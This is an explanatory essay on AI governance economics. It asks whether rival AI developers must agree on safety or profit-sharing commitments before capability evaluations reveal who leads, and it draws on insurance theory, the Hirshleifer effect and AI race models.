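# Agreeing AI safety commitments before capability evaluations reveal results

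## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Many of these companies have promised precautions in case a test finds such an ability, and some of their leaders now favour slowing down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies soon backed him. Developers could settle the terms of an agreement to slow down before their tests show which of them is ahead, or afterwards, when they know more.

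The claim is that the parties have to agree on AI safety commitments before capability evaluations reveal results. It comes from the economics of insurance. Two neighbours can agree to help each other rebuild after a fire as long as neither knows whose house will burn, and the agreement makes both better off. Once one house is on fire, the owner of the other has nothing to gain from signing, even though neither neighbour has become less generous.

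Two AI developers might agree that whichever of them first builds a model with a certain dangerous capability will pause until safeguards are ready. While neither knows who will be first, the promise would slow each developer if it leads and protect it if it trails. Once a test shows that one of them has built such a model, agreeing would require that developer to give up its lead in return for protection it no longer needs. OpenAI made a partly similar promise in 2018. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) quotes its undertaking to drop out of the race and help any safety-minded project that came close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) before OpenAI did. Under that promise, the trailing developer is the one that stops, and OpenAI made the promise alone.

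Many people think far-reaching agreements should come only after much more learning and reflection, according to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own safety policy, recalls hoping that evidence from its tests would persuade other companies and governments to act with it, so agreement would have followed the results. Policymakers face a similar choice, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

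### Evaluations, thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional safety promises, described an ideal evaluation for chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers would give determined people without expert training some money, basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They might set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. More often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real job, reasoning that a model that fails them cannot do the harder work. Passing is much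 weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because it may still lack the ability to do that work.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated precautions, including a pause, if a model turns out to have a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. The developer evaluates the model and, if it has reached the threshold, delays release or further development until the precautions are in place. Karnofsky notes that because tests are imprecise, a developer can leave a buffer and act when results suggest that the model is near the threshold. Companies list their thresholds, evaluations and precautions in public documents called safety frameworks. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. Anthropic was the first. According to GovAI's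 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place in time, though it has since rewritten the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI commits to stopping further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet the standard for that level.

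In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, that it could not rule out Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it judged that the model did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

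OpenAI made that promise by itself, and no rival owes it anything in return. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one party can make on its own, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. Either kind can be conditional on events or on what others do. A company's safety framework is unilateral and conditional. The claim about timing concerns conditional promises that developers make to one another, because only those can work as insurance. As a partial substitute, some voluntary promises include an escape clause of the kind Karnofsky describes, which frees the company if a developer outside the scheme comes close to building a more capable model. The clause limits what the company can lose by keeping its promise, but doesn't entitle it to anything from anyone else.

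### Judging a deal before and after the outcome

Risk-sharing is an agreement by which whoever turns out lucky compensates whoever turns out unlucky. Forethought works through a small example whose numbers fit the two neighbours. Suppose that exactly one of the houses will burn, with even odds. The owner whose house survives will have 100 units of wealth and the other owner 25. Each values wealth by its square root, a common way of expressing that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. Without a deal, each owner's prospects are worth

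½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = 7.5.

If they agree beforehand to split the combined 125 units equally, each is certain to get 62.5. √62.5 is about 7.91, so both prefer the deal.

The contract creates no wealth, since each owner expects 62.5 units with or without it. The owners gain only because it removes the gamble, which each would have swapped for as little as 56.25 guaranteed units (7.5 squared). If the fire comes before they sign, the lucky owner declines, because signing would mean having 62.5 units instead of 100. Negotiating a different split doesn't help, because any transfer to the neighbour leaves the lucky owner with less than 100.

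Economists call the first way of judging the contract *ex ante*, which means judging it by whether each party's prospects improve, given what the parties know when they sign. Judged *ex post*, once the outcome is known, a risk-sharing contract nearly always has a loser. The owner who hands over 37.5 units may well wish the contract did not exist, but signing it was not a mistake. If public news reveals who is lucky before the parties sign a contract, they lose the chance to share the risk. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

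Karnofsky gives another reason for promising early, which does not depend on insurance. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can accept an if-then commitment because they expect it to bring real precautions before long. People who expect those capabilities in the distant future, or never, can accept it too, because they expect to pay for little more than the tests. This compromise works because the two groups disagree about the odds, whereas the neighbours can gain from a risk-sharing contract even if they hold exactly the same view of the chance of fire.

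### Four assumptions

For the neighbours' logic to carry over to AI developers, four things have to be true.

1. Developers are uncertain which of them will be ahead. The odds need not be even. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers treaties between states that are racing to develop AI, argues that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still want to join, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A state with a bigger lead might refuse unless the one behind offered concessions. The argument fails altogether only if everyone, the leader included, already knows who will win.

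2. They dislike that risk. The square root in the example does a lot of work. Owners who valued every unit of wealth alike would rate the gamble and the certain 62.5 units exactly equal, and would have no reason to bother with a contract. Some developers may be further still from the cautious householder. If a company's founders or investors would rather have a small chance of dominating the industry than a secure share of it, they will turn down insurance at any fair price.

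3. Evaluations resolve the uncertainty. If the results leave everyone's odds where they were, developers can agree as easily afterwards as before. It is far from obvious that results do more than that. Evaluators design these tests to detect danger, and a developer can discover that its own model is dangerous while learning nothing about its rival's. News of danger might even make both sides keener to agree.

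4. An early agreement would hold afterwards. The developer that turns out to be ahead has the strongest reason to walk away. Forethought concedes the point for great powers, which answer to no higher authority and may shrug off sanctions if breaking the deal would win them everything. Remedies come in two kinds, in the terms of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*: "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to leaving, and "hard" ones, which take the option away. Without either, early signing achieves little, since the leader will abandon the agreement at about the moment when it would otherwise have refused to sign.

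Whether developers lose anything by waiting depends on how uncertain they are, how much they dislike risk and how informative the tests are. Signing early avoids this loss only if the agreement holds. If it wouldn't hold, the claim could be right that developers lose by waiting and still be useless as advice.

### Before what, exactly?

"Before the evaluation" can refer to different moments. On the strictest reading, developers must agree before anyone runs the test, when there is no result to hide or act on. This moment is hard to identify in practice. OpenAI evaluates its models during development as well as before release, so an agreement made before one test will usually come after several others. Developers also have clues to their position from the computing power they have bought and the progress their own researchers report.

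On a looser reading, the test can go ahead before the commitments are agreed, provided that the developer has not yet seen the result. A surveyor might inspect both neighbours' wiring and seal the findings in an envelope. Until someone opens it, the owners know no more about their risks than before and can share them on the same terms. The insurance argument requires only this, because it depends on what the parties know. But the arrangement needs an outside tester who is willing to withhold the result, since a developer that tests its own model is usually the first to learn it.

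On the loosest reading, commitments must be agreed before rivals learn the results. With Astra, OpenAI reached its conclusion one night and announced it the next day, but a company that wanted to keep quiet could wait much longer. During that wait, one developer may know a result that the others don't. A developer with a disappointing result is eager to sign, one with a strong result holds back, and each can try to guess the other's result from how willing it is to sign. Insurers call this problem adverse selection, where a market fails because one side privately knows its own risk and only the bad risks buy.

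The practical advice depends on what counts as the deadline. If the deadline is when the test is run, developers have to agree quickly. If it is when a developer sees its own result, they could gain time by having an outsider run the tests and report late. Keeping results secret from rivals would also delay the public news, but developers would then be negotiating under suspicion.

### Two literatures and no joint test

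The argument combines two bodies of work that developed separately. Insurance economics shows that early information can destroy a contract, and AI governance contributes the evaluations, thresholds and promises. Forethought comes closest to stating the full argument. It holds that deals which depend on shared uncertainty must come "early, or never", and says they require parties that agree on the odds, dislike risk and can enforce the terms. Its main example, however, is a division of future resources between the United States and China. Its case is theoretical and includes no capability evaluations. Instead, the odds in its model shift as time passes.

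Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two developers. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety measures can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the gap widens. In one version, each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a while, much as a company may keep an internal test result private. The firms never sign a contract, and neither compensates the other for falling behind. No single study follows developers from shared ignorance, through an evaluation, to the leader's decision whether to keep a signed agreement.

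## Why does early information destroy insurance?

The Hirshleifer effect was first described in a 1971 paper about inventors, Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Economists then worried that private firms do too little research, because an inventor captures only part of what an invention is worth to everyone else. The paper described an opposing incentive to seek information. Someone who learns a fact before other people can profit by trading on it, even if the fact is of no use to society. Eli Whitney, for example, patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to protect his patent, largely without success. He might instead have profited by buying cotton land before anyone else knew how his machine would affect its price.

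### Corn, weather and a knowledgeable outsider

To isolate this force, Hirshleifer assumed that markets are perfect and cost nothing to use, and that everyone knows what everyone else is willing to offer. People are unsure only about how much they will own or produce. In the simplest version there is one good, corn, and next year will bring one of two states of the world, say good or bad weather. Traders can buy and sell corn today, and also claims to next year's corn that pay out in only one kind of weather. Nobody can plant, store or invest, so trading redistributes corn but doesn't create any.

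Every trader has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 if the weather is good, which has a probability of 60 per cent, or 80 if it is bad. At the prices that balance this market, a claim to one unit of next year's corn if the weather is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5. Suppose one trader secretly learns that the weather will be good. That trader can sell claims to 80 units of bad-weather corn, which nobody else knows to be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. That corn buys claims to another 133 units in good weather, so the trader ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200.

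Now suppose an outsider tells everyone at once. Bad-weather claims lose all their value, the price of good-weather claims rises to 0.5, and each trader ends up with the same 200 units as before. The community has no reason to pay anything for the announcement, since the lone trader's profit came entirely from other people's losses.

Those traders all own the same things, so they have no risks to swap and the announcement doesn't hurt them. It can hurt people whose holdings differ. If one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's in dry years, each would like to give up some income in good years to get more in bad ones. If the weather is announced before they trade, one farmer's claims become valuable and the other's worthless, and neither can tell beforehand whose claims will gain. Hirshleifer called this a "distributive risk", which adds to the risk from the weather itself. He concluded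 that a community of cautious people would pay the outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

If the two neighbours agree to an equal split before the news, each is guaranteed 62.5 units. If the news comes first, each faces the original gamble between 100 and 25 units, which is worth only 56.25 units to someone who values wealth by its square root. Each would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units to stop the news from coming first.

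Either neighbour, A or B, would also pay to learn privately whose house will burn. If only A finds out and B suspects nothing, A accepts the equal split when A's own house will burn and declines it otherwise. That raises A's expected utility from 7.91 to 8.95 and lowers B's to 6.45, which is worse than the 7.5 B could expect without a deal. So each neighbour wants the information, even though both would prefer that nobody had it.

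*The Value of Information* explains that extra information can do harm when everyone sees the same signal and the signal changes which options are open to them. It cannot hurt a person who decides alone, because that person can ignore it. In the paper's two models, one of futures markets and one of life insurance, more information does good if those markets don't exist, so the harm comes through risk-sharing.

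B can't solve this by asking A to ignore the news. *Relational Communication* (2019) credits Bergemann and Morris with a general explanation, which is that information can add to the conditions an arrangement must meet before a person will go along with it. The equal split has to satisfy A only on average before the news, but afterwards a deal has to satisfy A in whichever position A turns out to occupy, and a lucky A will accept nothing below 100.

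Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will learn anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is learning what stays hidden until somebody looks, such as whether a certain alloy can exist. A capability evaluation is closer to discovery, since a model either has an ability or lacks it before anyone tests for it. Hirshleifer argued that his conclusions about public information apply to both kinds of information.

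### How the bargain shrinks as the odds move

News usually shifts the odds without settling the matter. Let p be the probability that A is the lucky neighbour. Without a deal, A's expected utility is 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p. A's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that A values as much as the gamble, is the square of that: (5 + 5p)². B's expected utility is 10 − 5p, and B's certainty equivalent is (10 − 5p)². Neither will sign for less than that. Whatever remains of the 125 units is the surplus, which they can divide as they like:

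125 − (5 + 5p)² − (10 − 5p)² = 50p(1 − p).

| Chance that A is lucky (p) | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90.25 | 30.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

The equal split fails first. A accepts 62.5 units only while 5 + 5p is no more than the square root of 62.5, or until p reaches about 0.58. At p = 0.6, A turns down the equal split even though the surplus is still 12, close to its maximum. The neighbours could still agree on 70 units for A and 55 for B. At p = 0.8, they could agree on 85 and 40. Some unequal deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, although by then there is very little left to gain from it. If the parties regard only equal terms as fair, they will lose the agreement long before the gains from a deal run out.

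A party that faces near-total ruin will give up resources for insurance even when it is very likely to win, so how soon an equal split fails depends on what losing would mean. In this example the unlucky neighbour still has 25 units. Forethought also works through a contest between two great powers in which the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser is left with one. Each power values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is equally welcome. There the favourite accepts an even split until its chance of winning passes about 0.92. At 0.9, the surplus is still 60 per cent of everything at stake.

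Waiting for news lowers the neighbours' surplus on average, even though news can bring the odds closer to even and enlarge it. Suppose that p is 0.8 and that an inspection of the wiring will move it to either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal chances. The surplus will become 10.5 or 4.5, an average of 7.5, compared with 8 today. Forethought proves a more general result for its great powers. If both sides use the same evidence properly, today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, or they would have revised it already. Because the surplus falls at an increasing rate as the odds move away from even, a shift towards certainty reduces it more than an equal shift towards even odds would increase it.

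The neighbours' expected loss is 50 times the variance of the revised odds. They lose almost nothing from a faint clue, but if they start from even odds, they lose all 12.5 units when an announcement settles the matter.

If the neighbours always divide the surplus equally, the favourite, A, gains no bargaining advantage by waiting for the inspection. Signing at p = 0.8 gives A 85 units. Waiting gives A either 77.5 or 92.5, which still averages 85 but adds risk. In the great-power example, however, the side that is ahead does gain leverage from delay. Forethought replies that the side behind can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that waiting would destroy.

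All of this assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. If each neighbour puts its own chance of being lucky at 0.8, each will demand at least 81 units, and only 125 are available. With these numbers, no fixed division can satisfy both once each puts its own chance above about 0.58, so the deal fails even without any news. People who disagree in this way may even be eager for the news, because each expects to be proved right. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to stage and yields $5 worth of knowledge about breeding. No single owner could cover the cost by betting, but several owners, each convinced of having the fastest horse, may hold the race anyway. He thought this appetite for information was probably stronger than the cautious person's aversion to it. Two confident AI developers might well behave more like the horse owners than like the neighbours.

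### Signing first

If the neighbours instead sign the equal split at even odds and only then learn whose house will burn, the lucky owner still pays, just as they would without the announcement. The contract is worth 7.91 to each of them when they sign, whether the news arrives a year before the fire or never. This is the basis for the rule that parties should agree before the results come in. The same news wipes out the whole gain if it comes before they sign, but does no harm afterwards as long as the contract is binding.

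Hirshleifer compared the two schedules. In one, the outsider announces the news before the market opens. In the other, people trade before hearing the news and can trade again afterwards. Under the second schedule, their original endowments no longer matter, and nobody has a reason to pay for socially useless news or to pay to prevent it.

He regarded the second schedule as more realistic. Trading is continuous and prices generally reflect what the public already knows, so most news reaches people who have already had a chance to insure. He kept the first schedule mainly because it shows how people react to public information. The second schedule is a reasonable description of markets for corn or company shares, but it fits two AI developers much less well, since they have had no market in which to buy protection against falling behind. Unless they have deliberately signed an agreement, they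 still hold all of their original risk when a test result arrives, as the traders do when an announcement comes early.

### When does public news hurt everyone?

Later theorists asked how far the result extends beyond simple examples. Green (1981), in *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets*, sorted the cases by when markets open and whether they are complete, meaning that people can buy a claim on every possible outcome. He considered people who share the same beliefs and hear the same news. If complete markets open before the news, and people consume only after the final outcome is clear, the news makes no difference to anyone. If complete markets open only after the news, and everyone dislikes risk, at least one person must be worse off than without it.

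The proof works by averaging, as the example of the neighbours shows. Suppose that a signal will move the odds from even to 0.8 in favour of one of them, and that they bargain only afterwards, dividing the surplus equally. The favourite gets 85 units and the other gets 40. Before the signal, each has an even chance of either amount, which averages 62.5. Signing then would have given each of them 62.5 for certain, which anyone who dislikes risk prefers. Each neighbour's expected utility is 7.91 with the early deal, 7.77 with the late one and 7.5 with none. The late deal still insures them against the uncertainty that remains after the signal, but not against the risk that the signal favours the other neighbour.

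Green's theorem guarantees only that at least one person loses. News can change prices in one person's favour, so that person can gain while the rest of the community loses. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, found that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy as a whole trades like one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. Two neighbours with the same square-root preferences meet this condition. The imaginary owner of both houses would have 125 units left whichever one burned, and so would not care about the news, although each real neighbour dislikes it. Schlee warned that an economist who models a community as a single typical person can therefore get the effects of better information seriously wrong.

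Two limits on these theorems matter for AI. First, Green compared having some news with having none, and he pointed out that if people already have partial information, a more detailed version need not leave anyone worse off. The neighbours do lose from every further clue, but that is because the example gives them a surplus curve that bends the same way throughout. Developers always have some idea of where they stand, so the theorem does not show that the next test result will do harm.

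Second, real markets are incomplete. Many risks can't be insured against, and news can then help people make better use of the few contracts they do have. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) gives an example with two traders, four equally likely states and only two assets. Each of two separate shocks helps one trader and hurts the other. A signal about the first shock leaves both traders worse off, because they can no longer insure against it. A signal about the second leaves both better off, because they can then use their two assets to insure more accurately against the remaining uncertainty. The paper also proves that in almost any economy with sufficiently incomplete markets, some changes in information benefit everyone and others hurt everyone.

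Green found that timing matters in incomplete markets too. He studied a producer who can sell a crop in advance at a price equal to its expected value. Some news is always better than none if the producer can trade both before and after it, but the news may leave the producer worse off if trading starts only afterwards. This result is weaker than the one for complete markets, but it also favours letting people trade before the announcement as well as after it.

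AI developers are far from having complete markets, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether a given test result would help or hurt them as a group. A result from Campbell (2004), reported by Gottardi and Rahi, bears directly on parties who can refuse. It assumes complete markets and covers only arrangements that everyone would still be willing to accept after hearing the signal. For every such arrangement that is possible with better information, worse information allows another that the participants would have preferred before hearing the signal.

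Most of these results also ignore any use people could make of the news other than trading on it. A weather forecast, for example, can help farmers who still have time to choose what to plant. *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) weighs this gain from better decisions against the loss of insurance.

### When only one side knows

In the Hirshleifer effect, both neighbours hear the same news, and the deal fails because they now agree about who is lucky. This differs from adverse selection, where a deal can fail because one side knows more than the other.

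Suppose that A privately learns that A's chance of being lucky is either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely beforehand. B knows that A has learned something but not what, so B still sees the odds as even and offers the equal split. A needs at least 81 units to agree if the news is good but only 36 if it is bad, so A accepts the split only after bad news. B can infer that if A accepts, B is probably the lucky one and B's own prospects are worth 81 units rather than 56.25, so B withdraws the offer.

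B does better with no deal than by offering enough to persuade an A with good news. That A would need at least 81 units, which would leave B with no more than 44, and an A with bad news would accept the same offer too. If the neighbours consider only fixed shares, they can agree only when A's news is bad, for instance on 40 units for A and 85 for B. The surplus is 8 in that case and zero when A's news is good, so the average is 4.

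Had both neighbours heard A's news, they could have struck a deal either way, on 85 and 40 or on 40 and 85, with a surplus of 8 each time. Signing before anyone heard it would have produced 12.5. Keeping a result from the other side is therefore a poor substitute for not having the result. In this example it is worse than publishing, because it adds suspicion to the insurance that the news has already destroyed. (More elaborate contracts, in which A's payment depends on whose house burns, could recover some of the difference.)

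Public information sometimes helps even people who want only insurance. *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) models countries that insure one another against bad years and can leave the arrangement at any time. Each country receives two forecasts of its own income, one public and one private. If countries had only one kind of forecast, making it more precise would leave them worse off, much as Hirshleifer would have expected. But a country with a bad private forecast has a motive to claim a good one, because a country that would do well on its own can insist on better terms. The contract therefore has to reward countries for telling the truth, which reduces the insurance it can provide. Better public forecasts make this loss smaller, and if private forecasts are precise enough, that benefit outweighs the Hirshleifer effect.

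Denderski and Stoltenberg fitted the model to data from 70 countries and found that private forecasts were precise enough in every group they examined. Persuading countries to publish what they privately knew improved risk-sharing about ten times as much as better growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund did.

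## In what sense do AI developers insure one another?

The neighbours' contract settles who bears the loss from a fire but does nothing to prevent it. Some agreements among AI developers would work the same way. Two companies might agree that whichever builds the better system will give the other a share of its profits, some of its computing power or access to its models. This deal benefits both companies by reducing the risk each one runs.

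In a restraint deal, developers promise to slow down or pause together. If that makes a disaster less likely, they will have more to divide, whoever turns out to be ahead. Test results affect the two kinds of deal differently, and most proposals for AI mix the two.

### Sharing the prize

In Forethought's example, a contest between the United States and China leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. This situation calls for a pure sharing deal. The essay says the reasoning could also apply to companies, but doesn't work out a case for them.

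On the logarithmic scale that both powers use, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0. A power whose chance of winning is p therefore has an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p) units. At even odds, that is 100 units, although the gamble yields about 5,000 on average. A deal has to give each power at least 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other accepts | Surplus |
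|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split gives each power 5,000 units, which are worth about 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. A power accepts this split if 4p is no more than 3.7, where p is its chance of winning. Both will therefore agree if the chance of an American win is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

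The odds already reflect what both powers foresee, so neither can expect news to favour it. Waiting for news still reduces their surplus on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 per cent and news is equally likely to move it to 85 or 95 per cent. The surplus would rise by 1,468 units to 7,484 at 85 per cent, and fall by 2,328 units to 3,688 at 95 per cent. The average is 5,586, compared with 6,016 if they sign today.

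The fall is bigger than the rise because every extra five percentage points multiply the least that the leader will accept by about 1.58. Starting from 3,981 units, multiplying by 1.58 adds far more than dividing by 1.58 takes away. The trailing power's minimum barely changes, so it can't make up the difference. Forethought shows that the surplus curve bends downwards at every value of p. News that can change the odds therefore reduces the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds.

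With the same figures, the trailing power can persuade a leader that would gain from delay to sign now by offering it more than an equal share of the surplus. If the powers always divide the surplus equally, signing at 90 per cent gives the leader 6,989 units. Waiting gives it either 6,254 or 8,154, a gamble it values as much as a certain 7,141, so it prefers to wait. But waiting is worth only 2,630 to the trailing power, which can offer the leader 7,250 units today and keep 2,750. Both are then better off than if they wait.

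Most of the loss from waiting comes late, when one side is already likely to win. If the odds are even and news moves them to 60–40 one way or the other, the surplus falls by less than 1 per cent. If the leader's chance is already 95 per cent, news that moves it by four points in either direction reduces the surplus by about 12 per cent on average. With stakes like these, the parties could wait through several inconclusive tests and still reach a good deal, but they need to sign before one side becomes nearly certain of winning.

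Companies probably have less time than this suggests, because a firm that comes second rarely loses nearly everything. Suppose the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser keeps 1,000. The surplus at even odds is then only 4,000 units, and the leader rejects an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds about 73 per cent.

### Restraint creates something to divide

Suppose two developers are racing. If neither holds back, the leader gets 10 and the laggard gets 0, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each gets 5. These figures are illustrative.

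A risk-neutral developer values a gamble at its average payout. If its chance of leading is q, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 × q, or 8q. Restraint is worth 5, so the developer will sign if its chance of leading is at most 62.5 per cent. At even odds, racing is worth only 4 to each developer, so both gain from the deal even though neither minds risk.

If a test shows which developer is ahead before the two have signed, the leader expects 8 from racing and will refuse an agreement that gives it 5. But the two would still have 10 between them with restraint and only 8 without it, so the laggard, which otherwise gets nothing, can pay the leader to sign. Any payment between 3 and 5 leaves neither worse off. A payment of 4, for example, gives the leader 9 and the laggard 1.

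The effect of the news is easier to see if the developers also dislike risk. If they value money by its square root, as the neighbours do, the surplus from restraint is 6.8 at even odds and 3.6 once they know who leads. The lost 3.2 was insurance against being the laggard, and no payment can restore it. The remaining 3.6 comes from avoiding the disaster, which the leader still fears, so the results only change how the developers share that gain.

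Waiting therefore does less damage to a restraint deal than to a sharing deal, although the safety gain may be hard to collect. Oddly, the unlucky developer has to pay the lucky one. The laggard must own something the leader wants or credibly promise future profits. If there are several laggards, each would prefer the others to pay. Governments may also dislike one company paying another to hold back.

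The result also depends on the chance of disaster. If it were 50 per cent or more, the leader would accept the equal split without any payment. If restraint left each developer with only 4, the total would be 8 with or without restraint, and a risk-neutral pair would have no safety gain to share.

### Do developers dislike risk?

An investor with equal stakes in two rival companies has the same total whichever one wins, so a company run for such investors would have no reason to insure itself against its rivals. These investors would still prefer a larger total, so diversified ownership weakens the case for sharing deals but strengthens the case for restraint that raises that total.

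Some of the largest investors in AI own parts of competing developers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings put Amazon's stake after the sale at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Both companies also sell AI that competes with Anthropic's, but they have little formal power over how Anthropic behaves. Their shares generally carry no votes, and the filing projects that an entity called Founder LLC will hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

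Founders usually have much of their wealth and most of their working lives tied up in one company, so they have more reason than an outside investor to want insurance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. He also concludes that Anthropic will hold back the pace of development only if the whole industry does. But a company that expects to lose by standing still may prefer a gamble to a modest guaranteed payoff, so fear of losing doesn't necessarily make it cautious.

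The prize itself can have the same effect. Suppose a developer cares so much about being first that half the prize is worth only 3 to it, where the whole prize is worth 10. In the restraint example, it will sign only if its chance of leading is at most 37.5 per cent. If two such rivals agree on the odds, at least one of them has a higher chance than that, so the deal fails even if they try to agree before anyone has run a test. At even odds, it fails whenever half the prize is worth less than 4.

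A stake in a rival is a kind of insurance. If Anthropic takes customers from Google, the value of Google's shares in Anthropic should make up for part of the loss. Only Google is protected unless Anthropic also owns shares in Google, but the insurance pays out when a competitor succeeds, and a test result can't cancel it. It can also be much cheaper if bought early. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. The price at the public sale was $83 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Part of that rise reflects the growth of the whole industry, and Amazon could have lost its money. But anyone who waited until the public sale to see whether Anthropic would succeed had to pay at least 16 times as much per share.

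### When sharing the prize makes the race safer

Sharing the gains from AGI can help even risk-neutral players, because it reduces the reward for deploying first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two such players, who can each deploy AGI at any time. More safety research makes a disaster less likely, but the first to deploy takes the prize. If the deployed system is unsafe, both players suffer equally.

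Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that the prize is worth 2, deployment costs 1, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each player 10. The player who deploys first can expect

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4.

The other player wins nothing and shares the danger, so its expected result is −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would get 0. But a player who thinks the other is about to deploy will prefer to deploy first, for an expected loss of 1.4 instead of 2.

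A bigger disaster doesn't change this choice. If each player would lose 100, the expected results are −19.4 for the leader and −20 for the other, so going first is still better by 0.6. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect", because the expected loss from disaster appears on both sides of the comparison. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes that are large enough to race for but too small to justify the danger. If each player would lose 10 in a disaster, it runs from 1.25 to 3.75, and it grows as the disaster gets worse. A player that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, since it thinks going first would protect both of them.

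Tan's remedy is to guarantee the second player a share of the prize. At an equal share, neither has anything to gain by deploying first. A smaller share can be enough to delay deployment until the prize justifies the danger to both players, and the share required is

(1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the system is safe, D is what a disaster costs each player and I is the cost of deployment. In the example the answer is 40 per cent. If the disaster is ten times as costly, it rises to 49 per cent. Google's 13.7 per cent of Anthropic is well short of either figure.

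Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. Better monitoring helps for a while, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. But a trailing player that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. The model treats its two players as identical and takes the size of the share as given, so it doesn't show whether a developer that already knew it was ahead would agree to give away 40 per cent.

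### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extraordinarily high profits to good causes. A company that doubts it will ever earn such profits gives up little by promising. Developers that never earn such profits receive none of the money, so the clause insures them only to the extent that they care about the causes.

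Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the proposal to a model of an AI race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety, from none to complete. Safety slows a firm down, and the firm whose capability minus its safety level is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. In the paper's standard case, two firms compete and each considers a rival's victory half as good as its own.

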